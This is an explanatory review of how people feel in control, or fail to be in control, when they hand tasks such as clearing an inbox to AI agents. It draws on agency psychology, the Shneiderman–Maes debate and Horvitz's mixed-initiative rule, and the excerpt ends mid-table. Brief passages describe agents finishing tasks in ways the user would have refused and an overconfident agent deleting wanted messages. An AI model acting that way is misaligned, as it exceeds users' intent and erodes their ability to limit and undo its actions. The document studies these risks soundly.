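# User agency and the sense of control when directing AI systems in natural language

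## Being in control and feeling in control

People increasingly operate software by saying or typing what they want. They may ask a phone to set a timer, or give a task to an AI agent, a system that carries it out through several actions of its own, such as sending email or editing files. User agency here concerns how much the person who gave the instruction controls what follows. It has an objective side, which depends on what the system lets the person do, and an experienced side. Psychologists study the experienced side as the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world.

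Software designers were interested in users' sense of control long before AI agents existed. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) quotes a well-known rule by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that interfaces should "support an internal locus of control". His reason was that users strongly want to feel in charge of a system and to see it respond to them. However, a user can feel in charge of a system without actually controlling it.

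### What happens to a command

Suppose a user tells an AI agent with access to their inbox: "clear out my old emails".

If the user speaks, the system first has to turn sound into text. The user has already chosen the words, and the system picks the text that best fits the recording. According to Limerick and colleagues, a recogniser that accommodates many accents is likely to misclassify more speech, and giving it more time to classify an utterance makes it more reliable but slower to respond. Typing avoids this stage and its errors.

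The system must next interpret the request, which leaves a lot unspecified. "Old" could mean a month or five years, and "clear out" could mean archive, move to the bin or delete for good. The user has decided that the inbox should be emptier, but probably also has unstated preferences about tax receipts and family photographs. Unless the system stops to ask, it fills these gaps from its defaults or from information it has about the user.

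The system then plans how to do the task, including whether to search by date or by sender, whether to open attachments before judging a message, and whether to try a small batch first. Most users will have made none of these decisions. During the action, the user's influence depends largely on earlier choices, such as whether the agent has permission to delete anything, and on whether the agent detects an interruption. Some actions are also easier to reverse than others. A user can restore an archived message with a click but may be unable to recover a permanently deleted one.

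Finally the agent reports, perhaps with "Done. I removed 2,140 messages." The system has selected what to mention, and the user has to work out from one line whether the receipts survived. The design researcher Donald Norman called this difficulty the Gulf of Evaluation, a term Limerick and colleagues borrow for the mismatch between a system's feedback about its state and how the user interprets it. Norman's Gulf of Execution is the distance between an intention and the input that the system accepts. Natural language seems to narrow the Gulf of Execution a great deal, since almost any phrasing will do, but it narrows the Gulf of Evaluation much less.

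So the user made one decision and the system made dozens, even though the system didn't mishear, ignore or exceed the command.

### Actual control and felt control

Actual control is the user's ability to direct, limit, stop and undo what a system does. In the email case, directing means specifying which messages to remove. Limiting means ruling out actions in advance, for instance by withholding permission to delete. Stopping means that an instruction to halt takes effect before all the messages are gone, and undoing means restoring what the agent removed. A system can offer some of these without the others. For example, an agent might follow a detailed instruction exactly but be impossible to interrupt.

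Felt control is how much control a user reports having. It often tracks actual control but does not have to. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives "placebo buttons" as an example of felt control without actual control. A survey of pedestrian crossings in New York found that most of the buttons did nothing, because timers changed the lights. People press them anyway, and most never notice that pressing makes no difference.

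People can also have full control and feel that they share it, though this case is less familiar. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) describes experiments in which a student rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys while a second person's fingers lay on top. The experimenters asked the student to sense the other person's unconscious muscle movements and answer easy questions on that person's behalf. The second person was working for the experimenters, heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students still answered 87% of the questions correctly, so the answers can only have come from them, yet they credited the other person with 37% of the influence.

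Software could easily make users feel more or less in control than they are. A stop button that the agent checks only after finishing its task would reassure users without protecting them. A complete undo log would protect users, but it wouldn't reassure those who had never heard of it.

### Two levels of the sense of agency

Psychologists divide the sense of agency into two levels. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes the feeling of agency as automatically registering, without concepts or reflection, whether one is the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who caused something, and it draws on the feeling as well as on context, background knowledge and social norms.

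The levels can conflict. Moore's example is an unexpected event that follows a person's action while they are alone in a room. The event doesn't feel self-produced, but the person concludes that they must have caused it because nobody else was there. Something similar could happen to the email user. They feel, without any thought, that they produce the letters that appear as they type. When they open the inbox that evening and find it half empty, they may have no such feeling, and instead reason that it was their doing because they asked for it.

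The feeling of control is hard to study partly because it is faint. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, point out that people rarely have an intense experience of agency, but clearly recognise its failure when an action does not unfold as expected. For example, someone using a word processor doesn't notice their control over it until something goes wrong, such as the cursor freezing.

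### How the brain arrives at it

One influential explanation, the comparator account, grew out of research on how the brain steers the body. It runs as follows:

1. A person forms a goal, and the motor system issues a command to the muscles.
2. The brain keeps a copy of that command (the "efference copy") and uses it to predict how the body will move and what the senses will register.
3. The movement happens and real sensory information arrives.
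4. The brain compares the prediction with the result. If they match, the person has a sense of agency over the event. If they do not, the event seems to come from outside.

The account explains why people cannot tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch, which weakens the sensation. The account also fits experiments in which researchers distort what people see of their own movements. Limerick and colleagues report one in which participants moved a cursor with a joystick while the experimenters bent the cursor's path away from the true direction. Once the deviation passed 50 degrees, participants attributed the movement to another agent.

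Wegner and Wheatley instead propose that people infer that they caused an action, much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. In their example, someone looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then sees it move. If this happened repeatedly, the person would begin to feel that they were moving the branch. This feeling depends on three conditions: the thought comes shortly before the event (priority), the thought fits the event (consistency), and there is no other apparent cause, such as someone shaking the tree (exclusivity).

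They tested priority with a computer mouse. A student and a confederate both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to the mouse, and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys. Every half minute or so they stopped, and the student rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. The student also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on the object named. Students rated these forced stops as more intended when the word came five seconds or one second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. Averaged over all timings, forced stops scored 52, close to the 56 for stops students had been free to make. The study was small, with 51 students and only 27 to 40 usable responses at each timing, but it isolates the effect of a well-timed thought, which raised students'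 sense of having intended something that another person did.

Synofzik and colleagues argue that the comparator account can explain only the basic feeling of agency, and Wegner's only the considered judgement. They also cite an experiment in which people kept their arms still while someone behind them reached forward, so that the other person's hands appeared where their own would be. When participants heard each movement announced in advance, they felt considerable agency over it, although they had sent no command to their muscles and so had nothing to compare. Synofzik and colleagues therefore propose that the brain combines several cues and gives most weight to whichever is most reliable at the time. Predictions from the motor system usually get the most weight because they are fast and precise, but feedback and context count for more when those predictions are weak.

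When a user tells an AI system to "clear out my old emails", the user's motor system can predict the sound of their voice, but it has no basis for predicting which messages will disappear. The user's sense of agency over the inbox would therefore have to rest mainly on what they see afterwards and what they believe about the system. This is an extrapolation from experiments on bodily movement, although Moore reports a related finding for brain-machine interfaces, which let people control a device without moving. With these interfaces, altering the visual feedback changed users' sense of agency more than it would for ordinary movements.

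How easily people choose an action also affects how much control they feel. Chambon and colleagues review experiments in which people pressed a left or right key in answer to an arrow, and a coloured patch followed. Just before the arrow appeared, the screen flashed another arrow too briefly to notice. When both arrows pointed the same way, participants reported more control over the colours, though their actual influence was the same as when the arrows differed. If the effect carries over to language, a command that comes easily to mind could make users feel more in control regardless of what the system does with it.

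### Late, altered and missing responses

Both accounts imply that a user's sense of agency should weaken when the system responds late, differently from what the user had in mind, or not at all.

Delay can weaken the sense of control. The brain predicts when an effect will occur, so a late effect is a mismatch even if it is otherwise right. The thought behind it may also have faded. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that people can link a thought to an action that follows within about three seconds if the link relies on perception, or within about 30 seconds if it relies on short-term memory. An agent that spends four minutes on an inbox exceeds both limits, unless the user keeps the request in mind. A longer gap also allows more time for rival explanations, such as a mail filter or a colleague with access to the account.

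An altered response fails the comparison more directly and is inconsistent with the prior thought. For example, the agent might archive the newsletters as the user had in mind, but also unsubscribe the user from them, which the user did not have in mind.

When a system doesn't respond, the brain has no outcome to match against its prediction, and the user has no result to claim as their own doing. Moore, however, describes an experiment in which a key press usually produced a tone. Even when no tone came, participants' perception of the key press shifted in the way that normally accompanies agency, apparently because they strongly expected the tone. A user of a very reliable assistant might therefore briefly feel that a command had worked when it had not.

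### Measuring the feeling

People barely notice the feeling of being in control, so asking them about it is unlikely to capture it well. Researchers look for a side effect of the feeling instead. The most widely used is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, discovered the effect with a method now called the Libet clock. A participant watches a clock hand that completes a turn every 2,560 milliseconds (ms), presses a key whenever they like, and then reports where the hand was when they pressed it. In a separate block of trials, they hear a tone without pressing anything and report when it sounded. These two blocks provide baselines, because everyone makes some error in reading a moving clock. In the test blocks, the key press causes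 a tone 250 ms later, and the participant reports the time of either the press or the tone. The researchers subtract the baseline error from the error in the test blocks to get the shift in perceived time.

They ran the same procedure with a magnetic pulse to the brain that made the participant's finger twitch involuntarily, and with a sham pulse that produced only a click. In these results from Haggard and colleagues, a positive number means that participants perceived the event as later than in the baseline:

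| What came before the tone | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 ms | −46 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms |
| Sham pulse (click only) | −7 ms | −8 ms |

After a voluntary press, the action seemed later and the tone earlier, which shortened the perceived gap between them by 61 ms. After an involuntary twitch, the perceived gap lengthened by 58 ms. Only nine people took part, but other laboratories have replicated the effect many times.

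A second experiment, with twelve participants, bears on the prediction about delay. When the tone always came 250 ms after the key press, it shifted by 97 ms towards the press. The shift fell to 35 ms at a delay of 450 ms, and to 11 ms at 650 ms. Mixing the delays at random, so that participants could not predict them, cut the shift at 250 ms to 32 ms. Unpredictable timing therefore seems to reduce the shift even when the delay is the same. Limerick and colleagues mention a flight-simulator study that found binding at 2,250 ms, so 650 ms is not a universal limit.

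Participants have to watch the clock, which is awkward if the task also needs their eyes, and *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* reports that changing the clock's speed changes the size of the binding effect. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012), which brought this kind of measurement into research on computer interfaces, also used a simpler method, interval estimation, in which participants say how long the gap between action and effect seemed. The error is the judged interval minus the real one. If the real interval was 400 ms and the participant judges it to be 350 ms, the error is 350 − 400 = −50 ms. The negative sign means that the interval seemed shorter than it was, which counts as binding. A judgement of 460 ms would give an error of +60 ms, which does not count as binding.

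One such answer means little, because people are poor at estimating fractions of a second. Researchers therefore average over many trials and compare conditions, and they have to account for the effect of the interval's length on the error. Interval estimates are quicker to collect than clock readings, but they cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or that of the effect shifted. Both methods measure a difference in perceived time, which some researchers attribute to perceived causation in general rather than to agency.

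### Asking people directly

The judgement of agency is easier to measure. Researchers ask participants afterwards to rate how much control they had, or how far they caused an outcome. The question is direct and works for events of any length, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or reason their way to a plausible one.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used both kinds of measure in one experiment. Participants pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right" aloud, and a game character then moved that way to win or lose points. After every trial participants estimated one of the two intervals, and after 18 trials they rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the movement. Between the key press and the computer's voice, the average error was −42 ms after correction for interval length,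 so binding occurred. Between the voice and the character's movement it was +31 ms, which did not differ reliably from zero. In their ratings, participants mostly thought that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction themselves, and mostly thought that they had not when the computer picked it at random. But whether the participant or the computer chose the direction made no detectable difference to the interval estimates.

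The length of an AI agent's task limits how researchers can measure the sense of control. Binding is most dependable over intervals of less than a second, and clearing an inbox takes minutes. A researcher could use binding for the moment when the agent acknowledges a command, but would probably have to rely on ratings for the finished job. Neither method measures actual control, which requires testing the system, for example by telling it to stop halfway and counting the messages it deletes afterwards.

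### From single steps to whole tasks

How many of the steps the user decides depends on how they divide the work with the system. In step-by-step direction, the user gives or approves one small instruction at a time and sees its result before the next. They might ask for all newsletters older than a year, look through the list, remove two, and then say "archive these". In whole-task delegation, the user states the goal once, such as "clear out my old emails", and the system chooses and carries out the steps. Between these extremes, the user might approve a plan and leave the details to the agent, or let it archive freely but require confirmation for every deletion.

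Felt control should decline as the system takes over more, because results come later and match fewer of the user's own predictions. Two experiments that Limerick and colleagues review suggest that it does, at least for the implicit feeling. In the flight-simulator study, participants dealt with conflicts between aircraft at several levels of automation, from doing everything themselves to only watching. The more the computer did, the longer they judged the interval between key press and feedback to be. In the other experiment, a computer helped people steer a mouse pointer onto a target. Binding stayed intact with mild help but fell significantly with medium and high levels of help, even when the computer did exactly what the person intended.

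Actual control need not rise and fall with the feeling of control. A user who approves forty steps without reading them directs very little. Another user might hand an agent their whole inbox but bar it from deleting anything and keep the ability to restore every message it moves. That user has given up most of the directing but can still limit and undo what the agent does.

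## Two opposed views: direct each step, or hand over the task

Long before AI agents could clear an inbox, interface designers were arguing about how much of a task the user should direct. In the best-known exchange, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman wanted people to operate software themselves, through displays that show what is there and what each action does. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act for the user while the user does other things.

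Most of those agents did not take instructions in ordinary language, as Maes pointed out, so the debate was mainly about delegation. AI agents combine delegation with language, but an objection to one does not always apply to the other, because a user can hand over a whole task by filling in a form or direct every step by voice.

### The case for directing each step

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe what successful interfaces of the time had in common. In a paper from the year of the debate, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he lists three features:

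1. The objects and actions that matter to the user stay visible.
2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons, and doesn't need to learn a complex command syntax.
3. Actions are quick, small and reversible, and their effect on the object appears immediately.

For example, a user who drags a file into a folder sees the file, watches it arrive and can drag it back.

His main example in the debate was FilmFinder, a program that displayed 1,500 films as coloured points arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to set the film length they wanted and pressed buttons to keep only dramas or action films. The display updated within 100 milliseconds, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. Haggard and colleagues found the strongest binding at the shortest delay they tested, 250 milliseconds, so feedback within 100 milliseconds should also help users feel they are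 causing the changes.

Another example is a stronger argument against delegation. Shneiderman's team plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The plot contained odd lines of points, which the team at first took for a bug. They clicked on the points and found a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like this. People who hand over a task may never see something that would have changed their goal. For instance, someone deleting old emails by hand might find an unpaid invoice and stop.

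Shneiderman also thought users need to be able to predict what a system will do. If software adapts in surprising ways, people have to stop and work out what happened, and they may worry about what it will do next or whether they can get back to where they were. He told the audience that pilots and nuclear control-room operators tend to switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what their own actions will do. In an emergency, they may switch off a system that could have helped them.

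Responsibility mattered most to Shneiderman. He said he favoured automation that made people more productive while preserving their sense of control and their "responsibility, responsibility, responsibility". He thought talk of intelligent agents encouraged people to hold the computer responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator had caused. One example was his own camera, whose autofocus Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. When a colleague used it to photograph one of the debates, nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it without knowing how it focused, and the manufacturer for giving no useful feedback. If the colleague had focused by hand, it would have been much clearer whose mistake it was.

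### Why a sentence can hide so much

In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) used Norman's two gulfs to try to explain why such interfaces feel direct. The gulf of execution separates a user's goal from a command the machine accepts, and the gulf of evaluation separates what the machine displays from knowing whether the goal has been reached. In their account, the more mental effort it takes to cross these gulfs, the less direct the interface feels.

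Each gulf has two parts, semantic distance and articulatory distance. Semantic distance depends on whether the interface lets people express what they mean concisely and in the terms they think in. Articulatory distance depends on how closely the form of a command or display resembles its meaning. Moving a mouse to move a cursor has a short articulatory distance because one movement mimics the other.

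Their example of semantic distance in the gulf of evaluation is a person who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank. If the gauge shows only the current level, the person has to keep watching it and work out the rate. A gauge that shows the rate removes this work. The agent's message "Done. I removed 2,140 messages" is like the first gauge. It gives an accurate number, but the user wanted to know whether the agent had deleted anything important.

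Hutchins and colleagues also contrast the interface as a conversation, in which the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world that isn't shown, with the interface as a model world, in which the user acts on the objects themselves. A conversation puts an intermediary between the user and the objects. The user can refer to something said earlier but can't pick it up and move it. They think even a text interface could be a model world if it returned a list of messages that the user could select and act on directly.

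Johnson and Roberts suggest that the choice also affects how people see the machine. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star (an early office computer with icons and windows), they say that direct manipulation encourages users to think of the computer as a tool, while natural language, being "inherently indirect", encourages users to think of it as an assistant or coworker.

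In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that large language models, which interpret requests to today's agents, may widen the gulf of evaluation because the same request can produce different results. They add a "gulf of envisioning" that arises before users type anything, when they may not know what the system can do, how to instruct it or what to expect in return. Unlike a menu, an empty text box doesn't list the available actions, and it accepts requests that the system can't carry out. Users also tend to leave out what they know. For example, someone might type "Write a toast for Taylor" without mentioning that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and plays golf.

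The gulf of envisioning is a theoretical proposal, but observations of agent users fit it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. The tasks were deliberately simple, and participants generally completed them and were impressed, but the agents' capabilities often differed from what participants expected. The agents also produced more messages than participants could comfortably follow, so showing users more of the work does not necessarily help them evaluate it.

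### The case for handing over the task

Maes argued that attention is limited, so a person with too much to do has to delegate at some point. In her account, direct manipulation suited a computer on which every file was where its owner had put it, but by 1997 people were using computers to reach a network that nobody had organised and that changed all the time. Typical users were now people who could not program their video recorders, rather than professionals. They also had more and more to keep track of. In a 1994 statement reproduced by Elon University, she said that people who use direct manipulation have to start every task themselves and keep watch over everything that happens.

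Maes argued that a better interface would not remove the need to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't repair it. She would tell a mechanic what she wanted and accept not knowing how the mechanic did it, as long as the result was satisfactory and saved her time. She admitted that she would never learn about cars this way, but she preferred to learn about other things.

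Kasbah, a marketplace that her group built, shows more precisely what control the user keeps. A student who wanted to sell a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, go no lower than $9, finish within two months and hold the price until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. The student made none of the bargaining decisions, but the $9 minimum constrained all of them. The claim that control over goals matters more than control over means is strongest here, because the student could state the goal and the limits exactly and the program enforced them.

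Hutchins and colleagues were explaining the appeal of direct manipulation, but they concede that it handles repetition badly, makes it hard to distinguish one object from a whole class of objects, and leaves precision to the user's hand. They write that in some contexts "there is great power in descriptions". An instruction such as "archive every newsletter I haven't opened within a month" covers thousands of messages, including some that have not yet arrived. A user can't do that by dragging messages, so words give the user more control for tasks of this kind.

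Some people also can't easily use a screen or keyboard. When an audience member asked Shneiderman how a blind person would use his diagrams, he called the concern legitimate and replied that blind users are often good at spatial reasoning and can navigate by moving left, down or forward. He also accepted that speech has a place for disabled users and for people whose hands or eyes are busy. People who use speech don't have to delegate, because they can dictate every step. But if each step is slow, handing the whole task to an AI system saves much more effort, and the realistic alternative may be asking another person to do it.

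### How far people delegate now

In the 1990s Maes's agents suggested web pages and films, and she doubted that anyone would ever build agents with common sense. AI agents now edit files, run programs and complete software tasks that would take a person hours, so people can hand over many more tasks that are too long to direct step by step. In *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the agent Codex, describes this change as a move "from asking for help to delegating substantive tasks". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that description because it sells these agents, but usage figures partly support it.

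Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on who decides what. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

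These users kept most control over goals and gave up most control over means, much as Maes recommended. But every decision counts equally in the percentages. The choice between moving a message to the bin and deleting it permanently is an execution decision, yet it may matter more to the owner of the inbox than anything in the plan.

The same data give mixed support to the idea that delegation suits untrained users. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs had success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Knowledge of the particular task made a larger difference. Across all sessions, novices at the task met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or above. Experts also handed over more at once, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five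 for novices. Users apparently need to know enough to specify the work and notice mistakes, but not how to do it themselves. In a reply to the 1997 debate, Guy Boy similarly argued that agents tend to change the nature of work and do not remove the need for training. However, Anthropic's figures come from a model's reading of transcripts and do not show whether people later used what the agent made.

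How common delegation is depends heavily on the group of users and on the measure. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) report these figures from a study of Codex by OpenAI and university researchers:

| Group | Used Codex in a 28-day period | Codex's share of the group's ChatGPT and Codex output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
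| Users at outside organisations | 17.3% | 63% |
| OpenAI employees | Nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

The researchers measured output in tokens, the small units of text a model produces. An agent working through a long task produces far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so the last column exaggerates how often people delegate. Growth at outside organisations has still been fast, since almost nobody there used Codex in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 requested at least one task that would take a person over an hour.

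The product also affects how people work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in the company's chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Delegation isn't increasing everywhere. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that collaborative use on Claude's chat site rose slightly, from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. Earlier research cited in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) found that people strongly preferred using AI as a helper to giving it full control.

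### What each side conceded

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He did not object to clever algorithms working out of sight as long as the behaviour users saw stayed predictable. A car engine adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver still just turns the key and presses the pedal. He praised Firefly, a recommendation site that grew out of Maes's work, although he joked that he couldn't find any agents on it. He also admitted that graphical interfaces still had no good way to record and repeat a series of actions, which he called embarrassing after 15 years.

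Maes conceded more, saying that agents complement direct manipulation and cannot replace it, that users must be able to bypass an agent, and that people should take responsibility for the agents they use. She also said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Her 1997 argument therefore did not cover agents that send email or permanently delete files.

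She also set a condition: users could turn over control of tasks, but "must never feel out of control". A reassuring display could meet the literal condition without giving users any power to intervene. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, separated the technical requirement of building a system that really is under control from the social requirement of reassuring users that it is. He wanted agents to get explicit permission before expensive or unwanted actions, and users to be able to trace and undo what an agent had done. He expected people to want fewer reports as their trust grew, but thought that full records should remain available, like bank statements, which customers like to be able to check even though mistakes are rare. Norman had helped make the case for direct manipulation in 1985, but in this paper he wrote of its "tedium".

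By the end of the debate, both speakers accepted some automation and some direct control. Researchers have since developed this combination into mixed initiative, in which control passes between the person and the system.

### Where the two views still part

Four disagreements remain, and experiments or usage records can help to settle each of them.

People disagree about whether giving commands in words weakens the feeling of control. Shneiderman argued that speaking uses the same short-term and working memory that people need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. Hutchins and colleagues add that language puts an intermediary between the user and the objects. But they also describe an expert who deletes a word in a text editor by typing "dw" and experiences this as completely direct. Since "dw" doesn't resemble deleting a word, the feeling comes from practice,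 which might have the same effect with spoken commands. Who starts the delegation may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research in which people perceived more control when they chose to delegate than when the system initiated it.

The reliability of instructions is also in dispute. Shneiderman doubted that computers could work out users' intentions from vague statements, and expected users to lose trust in a system that guessed wrong even occasionally. Language models interpret vague requests far better than the software he had in mind. But a limit stated in a sentence is weaker than the $9 minimum in Kasbah, because it works only if the model interprets it correctly and keeps applying it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a short request unavoidably gives the agent discretion over how to do the task as well as the authority to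 do it. The agent can therefore finish the task in a way the user would have refused.

Finer steps give users more chances to notice a mistake and reverse it, but Maes's argument about overload suggests a limit to how much control this adds, because users who have to check everything will eventually check very little. Hutchins and colleagues noticed a related problem in some early graphical interfaces, which required too many decisions at the wrong level of detail. Even hands-on users do not direct every action. In the Claude Code sessions where people made over 80% of the execution decisions, the agent still took about eight actions per prompt.

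Both views rely on users to catch errors, either by watching each step or by approving the important ones. Norman treated explicit permission as a basic safeguard. Shneiderman was less sure, and warned that consulting users before every change could annoy them and interrupt their thinking. Checks also help only if users can recognise problems. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced agent users to rate descriptions of failures, and the failures they rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. These ratings reflect what people expect to miss, which may differ from what they actually miss.

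## A third view: let control move between person and system

The 1997 debate left open how a system should decide whether to go ahead or leave the next step to the user. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) that a system should act, ask or wait depending on how likely the user is to want the action and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, an agent might archive a newsletter without asking but check before deleting a contract.

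### Horvitz's principles

Horvitz thought the agents of the time often guessed badly about what users wanted, acted at bad moments and gave users too few chances to correct them. He proposed twelve principles in response, five of which concern whether the system should step in. Automation should offer real value over doing the task by hand. The system should treat the user's goal as uncertain, weigh the advantages and disadvantages of acting on a guess, consider where the user's attention is, and ask when a question would resolve an important doubt.

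Another four principles limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, dismiss it with little effort, and refine what it produces. A system that is unsure should do less, but do it correctly. The last three are that the system should behave courteously, remember recent exchanges so that users can refer back to them, and keep learning from what users do.

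His test case was LookOut, a program that worked on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. At a low probability, it did nothing. In the middle range, it asked the user, in one mode through an animated character that listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". At a high probability, it opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, or showed the most relevant week if it couldn't identify a day and time. The user could edit the draft before saving it, so even this action was easy to undo.

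### Deriving the rule

Horvitz's rule compares the expected utility of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given what the system has observed. Then:

- Expected utility of acting = *p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted)
- Expected utility of waiting = *p* × (value of waiting when action is wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of waiting when it is unwanted)

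Let *B* be how much better acting is than waiting when the user wants the action, and *C* how much worse it is when they don't. The two options are equally good when *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *C*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The system should act above this threshold and wait below it. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9.

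Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what the user wants, because it interrupts them. This creates two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to archive an email. A correct action is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 0.1, and the answer settles the matter. Wrongly archiving the email costs 0.2, since the user can easily restore it. The expected utilities are:

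- Wait: 0
- Ask: *p* − 0.1
- Act: *p* − 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

Asking is better than waiting once *p* exceeds 0.1. Acting is better than asking once *p* exceeds 0.5, because the expected loss from a mistake, 0.2 × (1 − *p*), is then smaller than the loss of 0.1 from asking a question. If the agent is considering permanent deletion, and a wrong deletion means a loss of 9, *p* has to exceed 1 − 0.1/9, or about 0.99, for acting to be better than asking.

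| Action | Cost of a mistake | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.2 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Delete permanently | 9 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to about 0.99 | Above about 0.99 |

An agent should therefore archive a message if it is 80% sure the user wants that, but at the same confidence it should ask before deleting one.

The best choice also depends on how disruptive a question would be. If the user is in a meeting and the penalty for asking is 0.3, asking about archiving is never the best option, and the agent should archive anything with a probability above about 0.17. A busy user would then come back to more wrongly archived messages. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action can also be more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. This makes sense for LookOut, whose windows could cover the user's work, but less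 so for an agent that archives messages silently.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the system's probability estimate is accurate. Suppose an overconfident agent is 99.5% sure that the user wants each of a group of messages deleted, but the user wants only 90% of them deleted. Following the rule, the agent calculates an expected value of about 0.95 per deletion and goes ahead, and one in ten of the messages it deletes is one the user wanted to keep. The true expected value per deletion is 0.9 − (0.1 × 9) = 0, while asking would have been worth 0.8.

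LookOut also relied on numbers for how much different mistakes would bother the user. It came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. This gave users some control over when the system took the initiative, provided they could estimate those numbers.

The rule also doesn't explicitly account for felt control. A user may dislike an agent going ahead without permission, even if they would have said yes. Suppose a correct action is therefore worth only 0.8 when the agent hasn't asked first. Acting without asking now lowers the value by 0.2, while asking lowers it by 0.1, so the agent should never act without asking, however certain it is. Horvitz's framework allows such a reduction, but he did not measure how large it should be.

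Finally, the example assumes that the user's answer is informed and final. People may approve things without reading them, which would make a question worth less than the calculation suggests.

### Scales of autonomy

Horvitz's rule applies to one action at a time, but engineers had long described whole systems by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to the ten levels, from full human control to full automation, that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for operating undersea equipment remotely.

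A single level of automation can hide which part of the work the person has given up. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An email agent could do most of the work and still leave the most important decision to the user. It could find and sort old messages by itself, let the user choose whether to archive or delete them, and then carry out that choice.

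Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the user's role. They imagine giving the same agent the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each of five levels:

| User's role | Division of work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and works; the agent helps on demand | Runs the whole workflow and approves any action the agent suggests |
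| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads and seeks advice | Can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to edit its work or take over |
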